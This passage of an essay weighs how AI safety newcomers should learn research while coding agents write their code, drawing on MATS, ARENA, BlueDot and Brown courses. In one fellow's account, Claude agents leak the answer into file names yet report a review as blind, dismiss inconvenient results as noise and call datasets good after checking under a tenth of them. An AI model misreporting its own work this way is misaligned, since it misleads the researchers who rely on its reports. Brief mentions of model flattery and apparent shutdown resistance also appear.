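The scores are a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure taste with a written test. MATS knows only about the applicants it caught using AI. An applicant who used it more discreetly and scored 64 would be in the top tier, and their answers might not reveal it. Open-source mentors can no longer use starter tasks to judge ability, for much the same reason.

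It isn't clear how common this is. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 37% of 2,104 applicants had at least one answer rated as very likely AI-written by Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. These were application answers, not the taste test, and Pangram can mistake text that somebody only edited with AI for text that AI wrote. MATS forbids applicants to use language models for any part of the application unless a form or test allows it.

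The flagged answers may have been good. An AI system that can propose sensible hypotheses about nanobots and order the follow-ups well has at least part of the taste the test is meant to measure. Alternatively, the graders may have rewarded thorough, cautious-sounding prose, which language models produce easily. To find out, the graders could ask applicants to defend their answers in conversation, or show them a surprising new result and see what they change. MATS's data doesn't include either check.

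These applicants also make the test look slightly worse than it is, because they scored high but received few rankings. A rough calculation from the tiers suggests that leaving them out would raise the AUC by about 0.03.

Parts of the selection process are already suited to applicants who have AI. In the autumn coding assessment, applicants had an AI assistant and were asked to write ways of evaluating a language model's answers. The OpenAI group interviewed the successful applicant for 25 minutes, mostly about taste. The applicant had to present a paper received the day before and discuss their own research ideas. AI can help someone prepare for such an interview, but the interviewer can keep asking them to explain their reasoning.

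### What happens when a fellow delegates

Few MATS mentors seem to have written publicly about fellows who delegate coding to AI. Arthur Conmy, who mentors interpretability projects, describes a related preference on MATS's page for summer 2026. Conmy wants fellows who can execute quickly, and finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute quickly from scratch. Coding agents could suit such a mentor very well, because fellows can use them to work quickly while Conmy directs the project. Whether a fellow then learns to choose a project's direction depends on how much Conmy explains those choices.

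In a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that isn't about MATS, the machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos writes that he used to explore a new idea by putting together a clumsy version himself or asking a student to run a quick test. He says he can now get a first signal from Claude Code and a few days of computing, "without taking up anyone else's time". He does not know what this will mean for research in the long term. When he uses Claude Code instead of asking a student, the student misses out on a small task with a quick result and a supervisor who wants to discuss it.

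Others are more favourable. Nanda, who has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, thinks language models help newcomers learn a field much faster than they could a few years ago. A summary of a software industry retreat, also quoted by Willison (2026), describes juniors as more profitable than ever, because AI shortens the period when they take up more time than they save and because they have fewer old habits to unlearn than senior engineers. This contradicts what MATS heard in its interviews, though both could be true of different employers. A junior can also become profitable sooner without understanding more.

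*MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (Kane, 2026) is the most detailed account, written by a fellow about the January–March 2026 cohort. Kane had never used a GPU, the kind of chip used to train models, before the fellowship. With Claude writing the code, Kane was soon running experiments on 32 GPUs at once and getting results in half an hour that would have taken a night on two.

Running more experiments at the same time was harder. After some bad experiences, Kane settled on two Claude agents working on separate experiments, with another one or two making graphs or doing small analyses. Kane had tried running four real experiments at once, but could not keep them all in mind well enough to supervise the agents, and all four had what Kane calls "critical logical flaws". This limits the argument for speed, at least for one fellow using early 2026 models, because the agents could have run many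 more experiments than Kane could reliably check.

The agents' mistakes were not mainly programming errors. For example, Kane would ask Claude to run a blind review, in which other agents compared two sets of text without being told what distinguished them. This can show whether a difference is visible to someone who isn't looking for it. Claude often put the answer in the file name, such as "examples-of-sycophancy", and then reported that the review had been blind. These reviews had the same fault as the painkiller probe, because the reviewers could succeed without detecting the difference in the text itself.

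Claude also dismissed inconvenient results as noise and described datasets as good after checking fewer than a tenth of the examples. Kane found such problems by reading the data, using a small program that Claude had written to display it in colour, so delegation both caused the problems and made them easier to find. Finding them did not require writing the training code by hand, but somebody had to know what a blind review was for and open the files.

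Kane and a teammate presented their results each week to their mentors, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic, and Kane often learned at these meetings that a full day's work had been "doomed from the start". This is unpleasant but useful, because a day is a short time to spend on a bad experiment. The group also spent about five of the 12 weeks running small experiments to find a project, longer than most. Supporters of delegation hope for something like this, with many quick attempts and an expert to explain what was wrong with them.

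It worked partly because the expert was there. Kane also avoided two dead ends after learning over dinner that other people were already pursuing the same ideas, something no agent would have known. But Kane repeated some mistakes when setting up experiments and regretted not keeping a list of them. The account covers one fellow with two strong mentors, and the models have improved since. It can't show whether a fellow who coded by hand would have learned more in the same 12 weeks.

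### Will AI acquire taste first?

All of this assumes that today's juniors will have time to become senior. The next MATS cohort starts on 19 January 2027, and a fellow who stays for a full year's extension will finish around April 2028. OpenAI hopes to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. If OpenAI succeeds, AI may take over the decisions that need taste before the fellow has had much chance to make them, in which case months of debugging by hand would have prepared the fellow for a job that no longer exists.

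The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has also moved its expected dates closer. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved their median estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), AI automates coding first and research taste later, so these forecasters do not assume that an excellent programmer is automatically a good judge of research.

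Such forecasts can change before a fellow finishes the programme. The move from late 2029 to mid-2028 took about three months. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, then moved the group's expected dates only slightly earlier. A newcomer can't plan a career around one of these dates, but assuming that there are ten years left would be just as unwise.

A test from August suggests that models still lacked taste in alignment research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and asked ten AI safety researchers to score them. The test used 92 pairs in which one researcher had confidently scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale, and models had to predict which proposal that researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. Most of the others did about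 as well as chance, including some that were excellent at other long tasks.

Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time, but initial agreement was lower. Before anyone discussed the proposals, two researchers' preferences matched in only 53% of pairs. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% overall afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only among judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion, and it rose further when the gaps in scores were larger. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others came from misreading a proposal.

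If experienced researchers often disagree, AI may not need especially good taste to match them. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it got 69% right on proposals that answered different questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since August. But it's odd that AI-assisted applicants did so well on MATS's taste test while models did so badly here. Models may find it easier to propose plausible hypotheses than to tell which of two plausible proposals an expert would fund. If so, beginners should not expect AI to make that choice well for them yet.

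The usual reply to the timing objection is that human judgment matters most during the transition. OpenAI plans for its automated researcher to work "under human supervision" on both deep learning and alignment. Its mistakes could affect later systems, and people will have to decide how far to trust it before it has a long record. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, describes a common plan in the field as getting AI to "do your homework". In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he argues that the better people understand different approaches beforehand, the easier it will be to hand the work over.

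In TASTE, Baig and colleagues had to use people's preferences as the standard because there is no established answer to which safety research will turn out to matter. They recruited researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience from MATS and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. So some people who were recently juniors already provide the judgments that others use to evaluate AI. If the next group learns its taste mostly by agreeing with models, its judgments will be a poorer check on those models.

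This reply supports having some people with good taste, but it doesn't show that every beginner should write code by hand. If the transition comes in 2027 or 2028, people who are already experienced will do most of the important supervision. A beginner would have a year or so to become useful, so the best training would be whatever teaches judgment fastest, perhaps a few weeks of coding followed by a lot of checking agents' work. If the transition comes closer to 2033, which Kidd used as his central estimate early this year, today's fellows will be the senior researchers by then, and a slower apprenticeship would have time to develop their judgment.

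## ARENA and BlueDot: opposite advice on writing code by hand

Some people take a shorter course before applying to a fellowship like MATS. ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a four- to five-week bootcamp in London, has participants write code themselves to learn how models work. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, tells people on its 30-hour research sprint to let AI write all their code.

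### Building a language model in pairs

On most days, ARENA participants attend a morning lecture and then work through structured exercises in pairs. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, written by someone who had recently finished the programme, says they spend six to seven hours a day on this pair programming. Participants build and train a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, write reinforcement learning algorithms and design tests of what models can do. They also learn about probes like the one in the painkiller experiment. Many exercises come with automatic tests that show whether the code works, and participants who get stuck can ask a teaching assistant for help. In the last week, participants do a small research project, and ARENA encourages them to replicate a published paper.

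Of the 571 people who applied to ARENA's summer 2026 programme, 26 completed it, and they rated their own skills before and after. Their average rating for PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, rose from 4.3 to 7.0 out of 10, and for reinforcement learning it rose from 3.0 to 6.0. Their confidence that they could build a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2. After the day spent building GPT-2, one participant felt they had "learned months of work in just a few hours".

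These are self-ratings from the end of a month the participants had enjoyed, and ARENA reports no test of their skills. It did ask them whether their first ratings had been accurate, but their answers are self-ratings too. Most thought the ratings were accurate, a sizeable minority thought they had underestimated themselves, and two thought they had overestimated themselves.

Comparing cohorts shows how hard the ratings are to interpret. People who attended in January and February 2026 had rated themselves higher at the start in reinforcement learning and evaluations, and ARENA thought this matched its impression of an unusually strong group. When the summer cohort rated itself lower, ARENA suggested that its many doctoral researchers from other fields were especially aware of how much they had to learn, rather than concluding that the cohort was weaker. Both explanations may be right, but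 if so, the ratings depend on people's standards as well as their skill.

None of the published ratings is for research taste. The ratings for the week on evaluations, in which participants design tests for language models, probably come closest. Some participants said the exercises gave less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track, and some wanted more guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one. Yet participants' confidence in the subject rose from 3.7 to 7.3, more than in interpretability or reinforcement learning. They also thought they could have learned the week's material alone in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning. ARENA takes this to mean that much of the material was easy to learn alone. But without clear feedback, participants may not have been able to tell how much they were missing.

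The survey can't separate the effect of writing code by hand from everything else the programme provides either. Participants estimated they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the four taught weeks of material on their own, but one said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do it at all. Nobody did the same five weeks with an agent writing the code. When ARENA asked participants what it should add, after they had spent a month building models by hand, agentic coding was among the most frequent requests.

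### ARENA's advice on AI help has softened

ARENA used to recommend doing its exercises without GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code as people type. It reasoned that some details, such as exactly which matrices a transformer multiplies, are important for understanding how a transformer works. In February 2026, when ARENA published a large set of new exercises, its founder, Callum McDougall, wrote that some of this still held, but now leaned towards recommending that more people use language models to get through the material faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile.

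So ARENA and BlueDot now differ less than their methods suggest. McDougall's advice is for anyone who uses the material, including people studying alone, and isn't a rule for the bootcamp. ARENA's call for autumn 2026 applicants doesn't give one either, although the topics for its first week include using language models to "streamline your learning".

Beginners find it hard to choose which exercises are worthwhile, or which bugs to fix by hand, because they may not recognize what they don't understand. For example, someone who mistakenly thinks they understand transformers will probably skip the matrix multiplication, which is safe only for someone who does understand them.

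Some of the new exercises also teach more than coding. In one, students work out why an experiment failed to change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. In another set, they test whether a model that seems to resist shutdown is misaligned or just confused. These exercises are close to the deliberate practice that the painkiller researcher needed, because students have to look for a mundane explanation of a striking result. A beginner could let an agent write the code and still do the difficult part themselves.

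### BlueDot's case for delegating everything

BlueDot Impact accepts that there is a time for writing and understanding every line of code, but not during a 30-hour sprint, which is too short to learn both engineering and research. It wants people to use that time to practise research taste, which it describes as choosing experiments, forming hypotheses worth testing and updating one's intuitions when results are surprising. BlueDot thinks people develop taste only through many iterations, so it considers it a waste to spend hours writing code that an agent could write in minutes.

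People who delegate also have more time to write up their results, and BlueDot thinks the best feedback comes from sharing a project. This is a good argument for delegating, and it depends little on the number of experiments. The painkiller researcher might publish the 97% result on Friday, when someone coding by hand might still be debugging, and hear by Monday that the probe had only learned the topic.

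BlueDot adds that the most productive AI safety researchers already code with AI. The guide *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* supports this, calling AI coding tools essential to its writers' projects. But experienced researchers can delegate well because of what they already know, so their habits are weak evidence about how beginners should start.

BlueDot's advice on checking the code is less convincing. It advises people to ask the same model for a summary and keep questioning it until they are confident that the code implements the experiment they intended. That would catch some mistakes, but in the painkiller experiment the code did what the researcher had asked, and the fault was in the request. A beginner who asked "Does this file contain honest and concealing answers?" would get a truthful yes. Asking how a probe could tell the two kinds apart without detecting concealment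 would probably expose the problem, but somebody who thinks to ask that already understands most of the problem.

BlueDot's post is a short encouragement to people who feel guilty about using AI, and it offers no data. It also advises people to decide which skill they want and optimise for it. By that standard, someone who wants to become a research engineer should perhaps write more code by hand, and ARENA mainly aims to teach engineering.

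### A proposal to replace the exercises with research

A former ARENA participant and teaching assistant who had since become a research manager at MATS wrote *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*. The manager would make familiarity with the exercises an entry requirement. After an optional week of training in practical skills, including the use of coding agents, participants would do four one-week research projects. The manager argues that ARENA's exercises leave out the uncertainty of real research because they are small and each have one correct answer.

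James H, who works at ARENA, replied that such a programme would be worth running separately. James expected four weeks of research sprints to be more effective than ARENA for people who already knew its material. But most people struggle to work through the exercises alone, so qualified applicants might be hard to find. James also thought early-stage people doing open-ended research would probably need more help from teaching assistants.

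Neither suggests that beginners skip the exercises entirely. They disagree mainly about whether people can learn enough from the exercises without a bootcamp. The manager thinks a subset of the exercises provides most of the value, and recommends ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA, over the full programme. An ARBOx staff member thought research sprints would work better as a next step than as a replacement. ARBOx participants had rated it an average of 9.15 out of 10 for helping them develop technical skills, though that is again a self-report.

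The strongest support for the proposal came from someone who had completed both ARENA and MATS. They found the material on how transformers work valuable, but thought the most useful parts of the programme would fit into a week. Solving the exercises had not made them a much better researcher. They thought the hardest parts of research were taste, experimental design and asking the right questions, and that agents could now handle many of the details in the exercises. They could also name many excellent interpretability researchers who had never done anything similar.

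This is evidence that not everyone needs months of coding exercises like ARENA's. But people often can't tell where their judgment came from, and those excellent researchers presumably wrote a lot of code for their own projects instead, so their careers don't show that people can do without writing code themselves.

Writing the proposal also involved delegating some judgment to AI. The manager dictated it, had Gemini turn the recording into a post, and struggled to think of drawbacks. Gemini and Claude supplied about nine, including superficial projects and weak mentoring, and the manager had an answer to almost all of them. According to a later note, readers came up with the strongest objections. The readers knew who applies to ARENA and how people behave there, and the models had little way of finding that out.

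### Nanda's division between learning and research

Nanda's advice from September 2025 allows for both approaches. He told newcomers to interpretability that they should spend at most a month on the basics, including writing a simple transformer from scratch. They should then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, and after that work in sprints of one or two weeks.

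While people were learning the basics, he advised them to use a language model only as a tutor in a browser window, and not to copy code from it. He applied the same rule to ARENA's exercises, which he recommended. Once people moved on to research, he thought it was a mistake not to use AI for much of their coding. Even then, he wanted them to try writing code themselves when learning a new library. He found Claude Code tempting but bad for learning, because other tools made it easier to read the AI's code. If an important result depended mostly on AI-written code, he suggested rewriting the experiment by hand before publishing.

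Nanda expected his advice on language models to become outdated quickly, and some of it has. Current agents make fewer simple mistakes, so rewriting an experiment by hand is a less efficient way to find them. His advice about learning may last longer because it depends on how people learn rather than on how good the model is.

He was also enthusiastic about AI tutors. In July 2025, he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that people are often too passive with them. Someone who asks for a summary of a paper can't easily tell whether they have understood it. He suggested asking the model for exercises, or summarising the paper for it and getting feedback. Because models tend to flatter their users, he presents his own writing as someone else's and asks for brutal criticism.

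JRaviLab's *LLM use guidelines for research trainees*, written for another research group, is stricter. It says trainees should do a task themselves if struggling with it would build their understanding. They may use AI for work they have mastered, but not because the work is hard. This would rule out much of what BlueDot recommends, since a beginner has mastered very little. It would also require a biologist who wants to try one interpretability experiment to learn to write the training code first, which seems too strict.

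### How much each experiment has to teach

BlueDot's argument depends partly on how many more experiments a beginner can do with an agent. Suppose an experiment takes five hours if the beginner writes the code and an hour and a half if an agent does. In 30 hours, the beginner can do six experiments by hand or 20 with the agent. The beginner learns more in total from the 20 if each teaches more than 30% as much as one done by hand (6 ÷ 20 = 0.3). If the beginner spends another hour checking each delegated experiment, there is time for only 12, and each has to teach more than 50% as much.

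So far this favours delegation, because a beginner could miss half of what each experiment offers and still learn as much as by writing the code by hand. But a beginner can also learn something false from a delegated experiment. The painkiller researcher who believes the 97% result wrongly concludes that simple probes detect concealment, and may build the next project on that. If each false lesson cancels out a true one, and four of the 20 experiments contain an unnoticed error, 16 true lessons minus four false ones leave 12.

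| Way of working | Experiments in 30 hours | Lessons left after false ones | What each must teach to match six by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Delegated | 20 | 20 | 30% |
| Delegated, with an hour of checking | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| Delegated, 4 misleading | 20 | 12 | 50% |
| Delegated, 8 misleading | 20 | 4 | 150% |

If eight experiments are misleading, delegation can teach more overall only if each delegated experiment teaches more than one done by hand. If ten are misleading, the true and false lessons cancel out.

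On these assumptions, an hour of checking is worthwhile if it catches every error and more than a fifth of the unchecked experiments would mislead the beginner. But beginners usually miss some errors. If 30% of the experiments are misleading and the beginner catches half of those, checking leaves 8.4 lessons, barely more than the 8 left without it. A researcher who caught every error would have 12. Beginners therefore need good judgment to benefit much from checking, but the sprint is supposed to teach them that judgment.

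People also make mistakes when they write their own code. If one of the six hand-coded experiments is misleading, a net four lessons remain, and the target for delegation falls by a third. The harm from a false lesson depends on whether someone corrects it. One that a mentor corrects the next day may be the most useful lesson of the week, while one that goes uncorrected can ruin a year's work.

Nobody has measured how much a delegated experiment teaches. In the Trio experiment, people who let the assistant write everything scored 39% on the quiz, and people who coded by hand scored 67%. Comparing these scores directly overstates the delegators' relative learning, because some points came from guessing or prior knowledge. The ratio of the raw scores is 58%, which would make delegation the better choice even with an hour of checking. But if everyone would have scored 30% without doing the task,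 the delegators gained 9 points and the hand-coders 37, so the delegators learned only about a quarter as much. The experiment also had only four such delegators, and the quiz tested programming rather than taste.

BlueDot could reply that taste comes from choosing experiments and interpreting results, which a beginner still does when an agent writes the code. If so, each delegated experiment might teach nearly as much taste as one done by hand, and doing 20 would be far better than doing six. This argument is strongest for clean experiments with clear results, and weakest when the interpretation depends on a detail of the data that the beginner never saw.

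### Upside-down Tetris at Brown

Computer science departments face the same choice with more beginners. *Brown professors devise course to explore generative AI in computer science education* (Brown University, 2026) describes Agentic Studio, a spring course for about 20 students who had taken at least one computer science course. The professors wanted to find out with the students what agents do well, where they fail and what people still contribute.

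The course began with Tetris, which usually takes Brown's introductory students more than a week to program. An agent can write it in seconds. The professors then asked for a version in which the pieces rise from the bottom of the screen, and Claude began to make mistakes. One student said that the code "kind of worked" but was full of small errors. Tetris is a common programming exercise, but agents have been trained on few upside-down versions. Research experiments are usually more like the upside-down game, because nobody has done quite the same thing before.

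According to Brown University's *For Visitors* (2026), students kept journals of what they and Claude had each done. They reviewed one another's code and criticised one another's designs while playing the designer, the manager or the client. In an event called TestFest, each student's program ran against every other student's tests. A classmate's test could therefore catch a misunderstanding of the task that a student shared with their agent. Alignment trainees could do something similar by designing controls for one another's probes.

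Brown is still analysing the results. So far, most students worried that they did not understand their own code, and most also worried that beginners would learn less if introductory courses used agents. They found the reviews and design criticism very valuable, although some were reluctant to speak even in a small class. Differences in the students' earlier experience were more noticeable than the professors had expected, both in discussion and in submitted work. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, an agent had largely hidden such differences in finished web pages. Perhaps the differences reappear when projects are longer and students have to explain their work.

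These findings describe what the students felt and the professors noticed. Brown has not reported whether the students became better at judging code. Slides from a teaching talk at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) give a similar impression of another course. All its students built working projects, some of them very impressive, but the slides list reduced mastery and loss of control with agents among the bad outcomes.

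Brown University began a second course in autumn 2026, this one for people new to programming. According to the university's *Course Design*, students write some programs by hand because building things helps people form a mental model of what programs can do. For the first two months, their only AI tools are chat tools that produce code without testing and revising it, and they get agents in the last month.

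This order is close to Nanda's, but the course won't show whether it is better than another order. It has no control group, and its instructor, Kathi Fisler, has chosen not to ask how it compares with writing all code by hand. She considers that the wrong question now that agents exist. Her choice is reasonable for a department that has to teach agents anyway, but someone deciding how to spend their first month in alignment research needs an answer to a similar question.

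### Practices between the two extremes

Beginners have options between writing all their code by hand and delegating all of it. The easiest thing to add when delegating is a prediction of each result, made before the agent runs the experiment. Before testing the probe on the original model, the painkiller researcher could write down that a probe for concealment should do no better than chance there. A score of 95% would then be hard to ignore. A written prediction also makes the feedback from an ambiguous result quicker and clearer. The evidence for this practice is indirect. Pilots who kept thinking about the flight while the computer navigated made fewer mistakes, but none of the programming experiments asked people to predict results.

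Explaining code before accepting it has better evidence behind it. In Sankaranarayanan's trial, people who had to explain the code were half as likely to fail a later repair as those who used AI freely. BlueDot recommends almost the reverse, with the model explaining the code to the beginner. People can follow a good explanation without being able to produce one. A beginner could keep the speed of BlueDot's approach by explaining only the parts that determine what the result means, such as how the agent chose the examples and what it left out.

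Building one version by hand first might make later delegation more useful. In the 30-hour calculation, suppose that a checked delegated experiment teaches a beginner 40% as much as one done by hand. Twelve delegated experiments are then worth 4.8 done by hand, fewer than the six the beginner could have done. Now suppose that doing one by hand shows the beginner what to look for and raises the figure to 60%. One experiment done by hand and ten delegated ones are then worth 7, more than delegating all of them or none. The increase from 40% to 60% is invented, and the support for such an increase is mostly the opinions of teachers like Nanda and Fisler. Anthropic's study of coding sessions is consistent with it, because most of the benefit of expertise there came from getting past the novice stage.

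Another quick practice is to read the raw data. If 5% of the examples in a dataset contain some fault, someone who reads 50 chosen at random has a 92% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If only 1% are faulty, the chance is about 40%. Faults are easier to see when they are inside a single example, such as an answer that contradicts itself. No single answer about painkillers looks wrong, so the reader has to compare the concealing answers with the honest ones. Reading 25 of each side by side is therefore better than reading 50 in a row. The MATS fellow Kane found several of Claude's errors by reading data, which is encouraging but is only one person's experience.

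Mentors can also question fellows about code that an agent wrote, as Brown's professors did. One of the professors, Michael Littman, said they asked students to defend themselves by explaining "what is it that you brought to this project?" An alignment mentor might ask why the honest answers cover the subjects they do, or what result would have changed the fellow's mind. Such questions work best in conversation, because the open-source mentors who asked in writing sometimes received answers written by AI. Brown's students valued these sessions, but nobody has tested whether they improve judgment.

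They also take time from people who are already scarce. Brown expects training teaching assistants to review code and designs to be one of the challenges of its autumn course. A version based on ARENA's pairs could take less of that time. Two beginners would delegate separate experiments and question each other before either believes a result. They would miss some errors that a mentor would catch, especially if both had asked the same agent for "a dataset of honest and concealing answers".
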